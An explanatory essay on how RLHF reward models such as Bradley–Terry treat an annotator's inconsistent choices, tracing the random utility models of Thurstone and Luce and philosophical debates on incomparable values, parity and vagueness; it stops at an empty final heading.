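# Is a person's inconsistent choice noise or value conflict? Random utility models and reward learning

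## What does a reward model do with a person's inconsistent answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly where no program can check whether an output is right, as with a story or a piece of advice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models in three stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then ask people, called annotators, to choose between pairs of answers, and use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each output one number. Finally, they train the language model (the "policy") to produce outputs with higher numbers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

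A reward model is trained on people's comparisons, and people do not always make the same comparison the same way twice. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a short story. Answer A is accurate and blunt, and lists the places where the plot does not hold together. Answer B is kinder and vaguer, with praise for the characters and a hint that the ending needs work. One annotator compares the two answers ten times and picks A six times and B four times. The annotator's choice probability for A, meaning the share of repeated comparisons in which they pick A, is then about 0.6, though ten comparisons give only a rough estimate. It is hard to say what the four choices of B mean.

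### From six answers in ten to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives A the score r(A) and B the score r(B), the formula predicts

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equivalently, Bradley–Terry sets the log odds of choosing A over B equal to r(A) − r(B). The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. The annotator's odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so a reward model that fits the ten answers exactly scores A 0.405 higher than B. Only the difference between the scores affects the fit, so scores of 5.405 and 5 fit as well as 0.405 and 0.

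Training reaches this number by way of a loss, a penalty that the training procedure tries to make small. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it from the formula. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose, which works out as ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Now let d stand for r(A) − r(B). The ten answers together cost

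6 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 4 ln(1 + exp(d)).

The slope of this sum is ten times the predicted probability of A, minus six. It is zero when that probability is 0.6, which means d = 0.405. The average loss per answer is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a reward model that scores A and B the same, so fitting the six-to-four split reduces the loss only slightly. A nine-to-one split would give d = 2.197. If all ten answers favored A, no finite d would minimize the loss, because it keeps falling as d grows.

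The formula also includes a temperature, T, which sets how steeply choice probability rises with the difference in value between the options. If v(A) and v(B) are the values of A and B to the annotator, the log odds of choosing A over B are (v(A) − v(B)) / T. At a low temperature, a small difference in value makes the choice nearly certain, while at a high temperature even a large difference leaves it close to a coin toss. Reward-model training normally fixes T at 1, although an annotator would choose A about six times in ten with either a value difference of 0.405 at temperature 1 or a difference of 4.05 at temperature 10.

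### One label per pair

Developers seldom ask the same person the same question many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. On public leaderboards that rank whole chatbots, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, so win frequencies can be counted. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, far fewer than the theory requires for estimating a separate score for each answer.

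The reward model uses regression to compensate for having only one label from the annotator for this pair. It computes scores from features of the text, so answers with similar features get similar scores. If the dataset contained only the annotator's single label for A, training would push the difference between the scores of A and B upward without limit. The difference stays near 0.405 because the dataset includes other pairs of a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one, and about four in ten of those labels favor the kind one. The 0.6 is therefore a frequency across a group of pairs that the network treats alike. Different annotators will have labelled many of them, and some of the prompts may have called for kindness more than others. The frequency combines these differences with any inconsistency in one person's choices, so that inconsistency can't be identified separately.

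Sun and colleagues also describe what the usual justification of the formula assumes. Every answer has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and always picks the answer with the higher sum, so the probabilities come only from drawing an annotator at random. Taken literally, this account rules out the running example, because an annotator with fixed biases would answer the same way all ten times. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. The formula therefore doesn't determine why a person switches answers, and the choice of an explanation was based on something else.

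### How the error reading entered practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons by non-experts could train modern reinforcement-learning systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to compare them. They could prefer either clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them.

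When a contractor preferred one of two clips, Christiano and colleagues gave that clip the full weight of the training label. When the contractor called a tie, each clip got half. They excluded pairs that the contractor marked as incomparable from the database.

With the even split, the loss for a tie is smallest when the two clips have equal scores. The same is true for two opposite answers to one question, so a person who finds two clips equally good and a person who picks each one half the time lead to the same scores. The discarded pairs might have helped distinguish some of these cases, though not cleanly. Being unable to compare two clips can mean that each is better in its own way, but it can also mean that a one-second clip was too short to follow. Christiano and colleagues found short clips from the game Qbert confusing and hard to evaluate.

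They also built error into the formula outright. Their reward model assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers uniformly at random, on the ground that human raters have a constant probability of making an error, which does not shrink to zero however far apart the two clips are. The predicted probability of choosing A becomes

0.9 × (the Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05,

and can never leave the range from 5 to 95 percent. For the annotator with six answers in ten, the adjustment changes little: the fitted difference rises from 0.405 to 0.452. Of the four answers for B, the assumed random replies account for half of one, on average. The other three and a half fall to the Bradley–Terry curve, which Christiano and colleagues introduced as an assumption and likened to the Elo ratings of chess players. So the part of the model that they explicitly described as error covers about an eighth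 of the answers in question. Whether the rest are errors too was left open by the mathematics, even if the word "error" was now attached to the method.

The experiments partly justified the word. Most of the tasks had a score built into the software, and the researchers compared human labels with synthetic ones from a program that always picked the higher-scoring clip. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested human labelling error as the first possible cause, along with inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work. When the task is to raise a game's score, a label that goes against the score is a mistake, but there is no such score for comparing a blunt opinion of a short story with a kind one.

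*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, notes that comparison questions lack an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the outputs are similar. When the researchers compared four outputs at a time, they agreed with one another on about 60 percent of the questions.

### What current pipelines do instead

Standard reward-model training no longer includes the allowance for random answers. The training code that Lambert teaches uses the plain logistic loss, though he calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preferences with the same loss. Without the allowance, a mistaken choice between two answers with very different scores produces a larger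 loss. If the reward model scores one answer 5 points higher and the annotator picks the other, the plain loss is about 5.0, against 2.9 under the 2017 assumption. Some methods without a separate reward model still use the Bradley–Terry formula. The best known is direct preference optimization, which substitutes the policy's own probabilities for the scores and, as Raheja and Pochhi show, is based on Bradley–Terry. Other methods drop the formula. Identity preference optimization replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that aims at a fixed margin, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from comparisons.

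Developers now mostly remove ties and hard cases before training starts. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established RLHF at OpenAI, the instructions encouraged annotators to mark ties between outputs of similar quality, but the developers dropped those ties when they formed training pairs. That same year, Anthropic let annotators say how strongly they preferred an answer, but left out ties and the weakest preferences and treated every remaining comparison as a yes-or-no label of equal weight. Some developers prevent ties by using a rating scale with an even number of steps, which has no midpoint (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta used strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2, requiring a wider score gap for strongly preferred answers, but dropped the requirement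 for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

The filtering can be thorough, as in the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five annotators compared each of more than 40,000 pairs of answers on a six-step scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators could instead mark both answers as invalid, and one such vote removed the pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. If those still lay more than two points apart, they excluded the pair because they thought the task was "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three judgments and rounded the result. They did not train reward models on pairs that scored zero.

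Suppose two of the three annotators find A slightly better and the third finds B slightly better. The scores are −1, −1 and +1, the average rounds to zero, and the pair stays out of training. In any stronger split, the scores differ by more than two points and the pair is removed altogether. On this scale, the reward model is therefore never trained on a pair where the three retained annotators disagree about whether A or B is better. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished data and attribute this partly to the filtering. Because the procedure uses only one judgment per annotator for each pair, it cannot show whether the same person would have answered differently the next day.

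Other developers have changed the model instead of the data. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that plain Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs quite different scores. It uses a version that gives ties their own probability and pulls the scores of tied pairs together. Several of NVIDIA's pipelines use generative reward models, which are language models that reason in text before scoring. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses these because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, and trains them to match a "ground-truth" ranking, a term that assumes every comparison has a correct answer. The recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) scores each response on several rubrics and takes the mean. If one rubric covered accuracy and another kindness, the mean would weight the two equally, regardless of how an annotator would weight them.

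### Two readings of the four answers for B

On the error reading, the annotator preferred A on all ten occasions and chose B four times by mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make because the two answers are close in value.

If the inconsistency reflects value conflict, A is more accurate, B is kinder, and the annotator has no fixed way to weigh accuracy against kindness. The four answers for B are then not mistakes, and the six-to-four split does not measure how much better A is.

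The labelling instructions give the second reading some initial support, because they often leave annotators to decide how to weigh one objective against another. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which objective comes first when objectives conflict. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, but told annotators to put helpfulness first in the training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course gives other reasons to be cautious about assuming a single fixed preference: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context, and have many dimensions that the reward model has "squashed into one number". This evidence doesn't establish why the annotator chose B on four occasions. The remaining sections test the two readings against the mathematics of choice, the records of annotators who answered the same question twice, and experiments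 on why people switch.

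## Where do Thurstone, Luce and Bradley–Terry put the randomness?

The Bradley–Terry formula (1952) is closely related to two models from psychology, Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927) and Luce's choice rule (1959). All three can assign a probability of 0.6 to the choice of the annotator who picks the blunt answer A over the kind answer B six times in ten. They differ in where the randomness comes from, and only Thurstone's law describes something in the person that changes from one occasion to the next.

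### Thurstone: impressions that fluctuate

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, sets out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who judges the same pair on successive occasions gives different answers, so Thurstone concluded that the observer's reaction to each item fluctuates. He called this reaction the "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the law did not depend on the answer.

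In the running example, each time the annotator reads answer A, they form an impression of its quality that falls somewhere on a scale. A's scale value, S(A), is the impression they form most often. Its discriminal dispersion, σ(A), is the standard deviation of those impressions, which is large for an ambiguous answer that strikes the same person differently on different days. Answer B has its own scale value and dispersion. On each occasion, the annotator picks the answer that makes the better impression.

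Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, wrote the law out in full:

S(A) − S(B) = x √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)).

Here r is the correlation between the two answers' deviations from their usual values, and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The choice probability determines x. If the difference follows a normal, bell-shaped curve, it is above zero 60 percent of the time when its average is 0.253 standard deviations above zero. So x is 0.253, and A's usual advantage over B is about a quarter of that standard deviation.

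The general law has too many unknowns to solve, because every new pair brings a new correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases. In Case I, one person judges every pair many times and a single correlation holds throughout. At least five items are then necessary, since they give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case II extends the equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once, which is closer to the data that developers of reward models collect. He thought this safe as long as prejudices about particular elements of the items did not split the group. Case III sets the correlation to zero, Case IV adds that the dispersions are similar, and Case V makes them equal. With the common dispersion as the unit, Case V reduces to

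S(A) − S(B) = 1.4142x,

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. The annotator's 60 percent then puts A 0.358 units above B.

That figure assumes zero correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the same 60 percent would put A only 0.253 units ahead, and with a correlation of −0.5 it would put A 0.439 units ahead. Thurstone gave reasons to expect either sign. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. When one specimen looks unusually fine, the other may look worse by contrast, which makes it negative. An annotator who cared more than usual about kindness would also produce a negative correlation, because B would seem better that day and A worse. Choices alone can't determine the correlation. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if the dispersions are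 equal and the correlation is the same for every pair, changing the correlation only rescales the scores.

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone also called the dispersion the "discriminal error", but he did not mean a wrong answer. He warned readers not to confuse it with the customary error of observation, which experimenters measure on a physical scale such as weight. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he explained that the law of comparative judgment makes no reference to physical magnitudes, so there is no objective criterion for a correct judgment. The proportions in the law are proportions of similar judgments, not of correct ones. He was not entirely consistent, since the same article also describes the law as dealing with "errors of judgment". Later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he wrote that the dispersion describes the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of an item.

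In Thurstone's law, the annotator's four choices of B are accurate reports of the impressions that A and B made on those occasions. He allowed that people might misreport very small differences, but he thought this was probably minor and left it out of the equation.

### Bradley and Terry: a weighted coin

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry wanted a method for ranking. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters judge more easily, and tire less, with only a few samples at a time. The 1952 model gives each item a positive number π for its worth, scaled so that all the worths add up to 1, and sets

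P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

If A and B are the only items, the annotator's worths are 0.6 and 0.4. A reward model's scores are the natural logarithms of such worths, up to a constant.

Bradley calls the model a "heuristic extension" of the binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses. With two items, repeated comparisons are like tosses of a weighted coin, and the items' worths are the chances of the two sides. Bradley and Terry extended this to more items by postulating the formula above. They did not need to say why the same taster picks one sample now and the other later. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 for chess, where the random outcomes are the results of games rather than anyone's judgments.

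In a small example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and chose diets 2 and 3 seven times each. Given those totals, the judge must have answered inconsistently, splitting three to two between diets 2 and 3, the same proportion as the annotator's six to four. The fitted model gives these two diets equal worth because their totals are equal. Bradley reports the counts and the worths without calling any of the answers a mistake.

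The formula can fit any split of choices between two items. With three or more, it becomes testable because the same few worths must account for every pair. In a taste test of four versions of a product, the fitted worths of versions 1 and 2 were 0.108 and 0.519, which predicts that tasters would choose version 2 over version 1 about 83 percent of the time. They did so 80 percent of the time, and Bradley found no reason to doubt the model in a test across all the pairs. He found that it usually fits data from food and consumer testing well. When it does not, one or more of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack, which may influence the judgments whenever that item appears. This was an early sign that the formula can fit poorly when options differ in kind.

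### Luce: a rule about probabilities

R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) begins with the choice probabilities themselves. As Yellott describes it, Luce's choice axiom places a constraint on probabilities that an experimenter can observe, whereas Thurstone postulated an unobservable psychological process. The axiom concerns what happens when some of the options are taken away. If no probability is 0 or 1, it requires that

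P(A from A and B) = P(A from the full set) / (P(A from the full set) + P(B from the full set)).

Suppose the annotator can also choose a third answer, C, which summarizes the plot, and picks A 30 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 50 percent. Luce's axiom predicts that without C, the annotator would pick A with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 percent. Under the axiom, the ratio of A to B stays at three to two regardless of the other options, but people's choices tend to violate this when some options are much more alike than others.

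Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number v such that the probability of choosing an option is its v divided by the sum of the v's of all available options. This is called the ratio rule, and for two options it is the Bradley–Terry formula with v in place of π. Economists know it as the multinomial logit model, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the two are equivalent.

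The v's in the ratio rule stay fixed between occasions, and the rule has no noise term to interpret as error. Luce took the choice probability as basic and did not derive it from an underlying value that the person sometimes fails to act on.

Despite this difference, the ratio rule and Thurstone's Case V make almost the same predictions for pairs. If a person picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, the ratio rule predicts that they will pick A over C 69.2 percent of the time, and Case V predicts 69.4 percent. Even if both figures are 90 percent, the predictions are 98.8 and 99.5 percent. Luce included a table of such comparisons in his book. Bradley cites a test on typewriter carbon papers in which the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models gave very similar results.

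### How random draws lead to Luce's rule

Luce asked whether some other distribution of Thurstone's impressions would give the ratio rule exactly. Holman and Marley found one, and Luce and Patrick Suppes published the result in 1965. They used what is now usually called the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which

P(X < x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

In a random utility model, each option's value is drawn afresh on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the highest value. Here the value is u + X, where u is the option's fixed score and X is a fresh Gumbel draw, independent of the draws for the other options.

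The proof that Yellott gives turns the choice into a race. A Gumbel draw X equals −ln(Y), where Y is a random waiting time with an average of 1, for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Let v = exp(u). Then

u + X = ln(v) − ln(Y) = ln(v / Y).

The option with the highest total is therefore the one with the largest v / Y, or equivalently the smallest Y / v. Dividing the waiting time Y by v gives the waiting time for an event that happens at rate v, so the person picks the option whose event happens first.

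For A's event to come first at time t, it has to happen at that moment, with density v(A) exp(−v(A)t), and B's event must not have happened yet, which has probability exp(−v(B)t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

∫ v(A) exp(−(v(A) + v(B))t) dt = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)),

with t running from zero to infinity. This is Luce's ratio rule for two options. Substituting exp(u) for v gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with the fixed scores u as the reward model's scores. If A's event happens three times an hour on average and B's happens twice, A's comes first three times in five. Each further option adds one more factor to the product, so the proof also covers larger sets.

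The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, which here has a standard deviation of 1.814. The annotator's score difference of 0.405 is therefore 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 0.253 under Thurstone's normal curve. The two values differ slightly only because the curves have different shapes.

Gumbel draws are sufficient to derive the formula, but the derivation doesn't show that anything in the annotator follows a Gumbel distribution. Yellott showed that, for choices between two options, other distributions of independent draws lead to the same formula. For choices among three or more options, only the Gumbel does, a result that extended earlier proofs by Yellott and by the economist Daniel McFadden. If the draws may depend on one another, their distribution can't be identified from choices at all. Since reward models usually learn from pairs,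 their training data can't show that the annotator's values fluctuate in this way, or that they fluctuate at all.

### Perception, response, preference and the analyst's ignorance

The randomness in the formula could come from the annotator's perception. The annotator might notice one day that A correctly points out a plot hole and miss it another day, while caring about accuracy just as much on both days. This fits Thurstone's account most directly, though his neutral term also covers changes in what the person values. With weights or shades of gray, an experimenter can hold the object constant and treat the variation as perceptual. With feedback on a short story, it is much harder to tell whether the annotator noticed B's kindness more on a given day or valued it more.

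Randomness can also come from the response. The annotator prefers A but clicks on B, or loses track of which answer was which. This error occurs after the person has valued and compared the options. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call it "response noise" and distinguish it from "preference noise", in which the person's preferences vary from one occasion to the next. For example, an annotator who puts more weight on kindness on Tuesday than on Monday can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and both answers match what they preferred at the time.

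The two can occur together. Bhatia and Loomes combine them by drawing the person's preferences afresh for each choice and then applying a logistic response rule to the resulting difference in value. The overall choice probability is the average over all the draws:

P(A over B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(U(A) − U(B)))),

where U is the value of an option under that occasion's preferences, and θ is the inverse of the temperature. A higher θ means fewer response errors.

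Their first example is a choice between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person values x dollars at x to the power α, and so prefers the sure $5 when α is below 1 and the gamble when α is above 1. If α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 and θ is 1, the person prefers the sure $5 on 60 percent of occasions but chooses the gamble slightly more than half the time. The sure $5 is never worth more than about 0.66 units above the gamble, while the gamble can be worth as much as 3.04 units above the sure $5. Response errors are more common when the difference is small, so they overturn many preferences for the $5 but few of the stronger preferences for the gamble.

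If an annotator's preferences vary and their responses contain errors, an annotator who picks A six times in ten may therefore not have preferred A on most occasions. Bhatia and Loomes also simulated choices with both sources of randomness, then fitted a model that allowed only response error. The fitted model made risk-neutral people look risk-averse.

They cite evidence for both sources from choices in which one gamble is transparently better than another. A model with only response error predicts far more choices of the worse gamble than experimenters observe, because it makes errors frequent when the gambles differ little in value. A model with only preference variation predicts that nobody ever picks the worse gamble, yet some people do. Similarly, if an annotator compares A with a copy that contains one added spelling mistake, variation in their weights on accuracy and kindness gives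 them no reason to pick the copy. Picking it would point to response error or a lapse of attention.

Finally, the randomness could lie in what the analyst does not know. The economist Charles Manski pioneered this interpretation in *The structure of random utility models* (1977). Ok and Tserenjigmid report in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (2022) that many economists see a person's choice as deterministic but only partly known to the modeler, while psychologists tend to see choice as probabilistic in itself. McFadden, whose 1974 work made the logit model a standard tool in economics, likewise used the random term for individual tastes that the analyst's variables leave out.

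Manski's interpretation is simplest to apply when many people each choose once, since people with different hidden tastes will choose differently. When one person answers the same question ten times, a fixed taste that the analyst can't see cannot explain why the answers vary. Something must have differed between the occasions, such as the order of the answers on the screen, the previous task or the annotator's mood. The analyst's ignorance of that difference explains why the choices look random, but to explain them fully we still have to identify what changed, which may be perception, response or preference.

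A person whose preferences vary may still have a definite preference on each occasion, so varying preferences are also not the same as value conflict.

### Where the word "noise" comes in

For two options, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that d + ε is greater than zero, where d is the difference in scores and ε is a random number from the logistic distribution. For the annotator, d is 0.405. If the annotator always prefers A by 0.405 and ε represents slips in responding, the four choices of B are errors. If d + ε is the annotator's actual preference on each occasion, none of those choices is an error. Both readings give a 0.6 probability of choosing A, so repeating this one comparison would not distinguish them, however many times it was done.

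Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the probabilities in Luce's model could also come from a person who is indifferent between the options, from one who cannot rank them, or from one who knows which is best and occasionally tries another. They treat their tests as necessary conditions only. For example, if someone picks x over y 99 percent of the time, the choices pass the test for indifference, but Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that the person prefers x and picks y because of "mistakes or changing moods". So even a very lopsided split doesn't show whether the rare choices are errors or brief changes of preference.

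The formulas of Bradley and Terry and of Luce do not need the random term ε, which later work added to connect them with Thurstone's law. Fifty years after that law appeared, Yellott introduced the sum of a fixed score and a random draw as a way to capture the idea of a "true" scale value "perturbed by random noise". Thurstone defined the scale value as the most common impression, which need not be truer than the others. He called the spread of impressions an error, but the mathematics does not require the interpretation that a person has one true preference and sometimes departs from it.

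The mathematics does require each option to have a single number and the choice probability to depend only on the difference between two numbers. Thurstone's general law was more flexible, because the spread could vary from pair to pair. Two answers might be 0.358 units apart, like A and B, but so similar in content that the annotator's impressions of them rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.94. The annotator would then pick the better one about 85 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for A and B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would put the two similar answers about 1.7 points apart and A and B only 0.405 apart, although both pairs have the same difference in scale value. The score difference depends on both how much better one option is and how independently the person's impressions of the two options vary.

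## What makes a choice hard when values conflict?

The models of Thurstone, Luce, and Bradley and Terry assign each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are tied. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of options fit neither description, even for a person who has considered them carefully. Their main argument is about what happens when one option improves slightly.

### The small-improvement argument

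The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells a 1986 example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Law would pay better and music would be more fulfilling, and the person judges that neither career is better for them overall. The law firm then raises its offer by $1,000 a year. The person thinks the new offer is better than the old one, but still does not think law is better than music.

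If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have settled the choice, just as a small extra weight tips a balanced scale. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who has written about such cases since the 1990s, sets out the reasoning in *Hard Choices* (2017). Here are her steps, with the two careers filled in:

1. Neither law nor music is better than the other.
2. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
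3. Law with the raise is not better than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, music could take the place of law in step 2, and law with the raise would be better than music. That contradicts step 3, so they are not equally good.

The argument therefore needs the three judgments in steps 1 to 3, and the principle that equally good things can replace each other in any comparison. The judgments must also all concern the same question, which here is how good each career would be for this person overall. If the person compared the two law offers by salary and then compared law with music by artistic achievement, the judgments could not be combined. The improvement must also be noticeable, and Chang recommends making it bigger if it is so slight that the person might have misjudged it.

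An earlier form of the argument, which Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, concerned preferences instead of value. It applies directly to the annotator who picks the blunt answer A over the kind answer B six times in ten. Suppose someone adds one more accurate and useful criticism to A. If the annotator was indifferent before, they should now pick A every time.

Some philosophers reject the conclusion because they think it follows from the logic of comparative words that, of any two things that can be good, one is at least as good as the other. On their view, anyone who accepts all of the first three steps has misjudged at least one.

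### Values without a common unit

A choice between money and artistic fulfilment is not hard merely because they have no obvious common unit. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no single scale of units can measure both, and incomparable if they stand in no comparative relation at all. Incommensurable things can be easy to compare. For example, achieving a lifetime goal does far more for a person's well-being than eating a gourmet meal, though nobody could say it does 6.4 times as much. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, because a common unit would make them comparable. Raz, however, used the two words interchangeably.

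Chang also distinguishes comparing values from comparing the options that have them. Even if accuracy and kindness can't be ranked in the abstract, a slightly brusque answer that finds every serious fault in a story can be clearly better than a warm answer that gets the plot wrong. Labelling instructions that mention several values therefore don't make every comparison hard. A comparison is hard when neither answer would win under every reasonable weighting of the values.

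### Is the person merely unsure?

A simpler explanation is that one career is better, or the two are equal, and the person does not know which. This would also explain why the raise does not settle the choice. If the person thinks law could be anything from much better to much worse than music, $1,000 a year is too little to remove the doubt. The small-improvement test can therefore rule out simple indifference, but it can't distinguish value conflict from uncertainty.

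Chang has two answers. The first uses cases where people are the authority on the question. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and judge that neither tastes better to you right now. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, and still judge that neither tastes better. You already have all the information you need, because the question is only how they taste to you. In Chang's more serious example, a patient must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and the question is which would hurt more.

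Her second answer covers questions people can be wrong about. She argues that choosing requires only "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence given the stakes. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights, but would need more confidence that they had not left a baby in the car. Similarly, a person can be sure enough that neither career is better and that the two are not equal.

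The first answer is more convincing, but how convincing depends on what the annotator is asked. An annotator's own judgment nearly settles which feedback they like better, but they can be mistaken about which would help the writer more, so uncertainty remains a plausible explanation for why that second choice is hard.

Peterson (2007), in *Om velighet* (Swedish for "On indecision"), raises a different problem for the idea of a hidden preference. Nobody learns what the hidden preference was if a person stays undecided, and a person who eventually decides may have discovered it or formed a new one. Peterson adds that indecision comes in degrees. He is less torn between Coca-Cola and Pepsi than between Coca-Cola and Fanta, whereas a hidden preference would just be for one drink or the other. A defender of hidden preferences could say that the degrees describe how confident he is about his own,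 which Peterson finds possible but needlessly complicated.

### Incomparable or on a par?

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. In *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 essay collection, Andersson and Herlitz quote the passage where he treats the small-improvement pattern as the mark of incomparability. Raz still thought that people could choose rationally between incomparable options, because they have good reasons for each. For example, someone who can't compare a pear with a banana can rationally choose the pear because they want it.

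Chang objects that Raz can't bring in the person's wants at that stage. If wanting the pear is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and the pear may have been better all along. If it isn't relevant, counting it now changes the question. She calls choosing between truly incomparable options "plumping", and thinks it would be arbitrary in a way that lies outside reason. In "picking" between equally good options, by contrast, either choice is rationally justified. Since people can choose careers rationally, she infers that the careers in hard choices are comparable. Defenders of Raz can reject this inference if they hold that choosing an option is rational whenever no alternative is better.

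Chang herself thinks law and music are on a par. This is a fourth relation, in which two options are comparable but neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. She explains it using the difference in value between the options, which has a size and can favor one of them. If one option is better, the difference is greater than zero and favors that option. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favors neither. The two careers are of roughly the same standard overall, but they are good in very different ways. Weights can't differ in this way, so a scale is a poor model for such comparisons.

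Chang argues in small steps that such options are comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so those two can be compared. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one to Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics have likened this argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough of them does.

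Chang's teacher Derek Parfit also believed that differences in value can be larger or smaller even when no unit measures them. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang suspects that Parfit still recognized only the three familiar relations (better, worse and equal) and argues that he should have added parity as a fourth.

### Is "better than" vague?

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, attributes hard cases to vagueness in "better than" rather than to a new relation between options. He compares an adventurous career with a series of secure careers that differ only in income. The secure career is better at the highest incomes, and the adventurous one is better at the lowest. There may be a zone in between with no definite answer. Raz and Chang would say that in this zone it is false that either career is better. Broome thinks it is neither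 true nor false, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome's main argument relied on his "collapsing principle," which says that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. He defended it with an example in which a new suburb must be named after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was, the suburb should clearly be named after Exe. The principle implies that a zone where it is false that either option is better can't have blurred edges. At a blurred upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better but not false that the secure one is, so the secure one would be better. Since sharp edges seem implausible, he concluded that the whole zone is vague.

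Luke Elson later found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. For holidays, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France is definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, accepts that the principle fails in some cases but still holds that hard choices are cases of vagueness. Elson defends the same view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

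Chang's chapter in that collection raises a different objection. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can settle the matter by agreeing to call him bald. But declaring law the better career doesn't settle the matter, because the person still wants to know how the two careers compare. The importance of careers doesn't fully explain this, since a teacher who arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful also leaves the question open.

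### Levi's unresolved conflict

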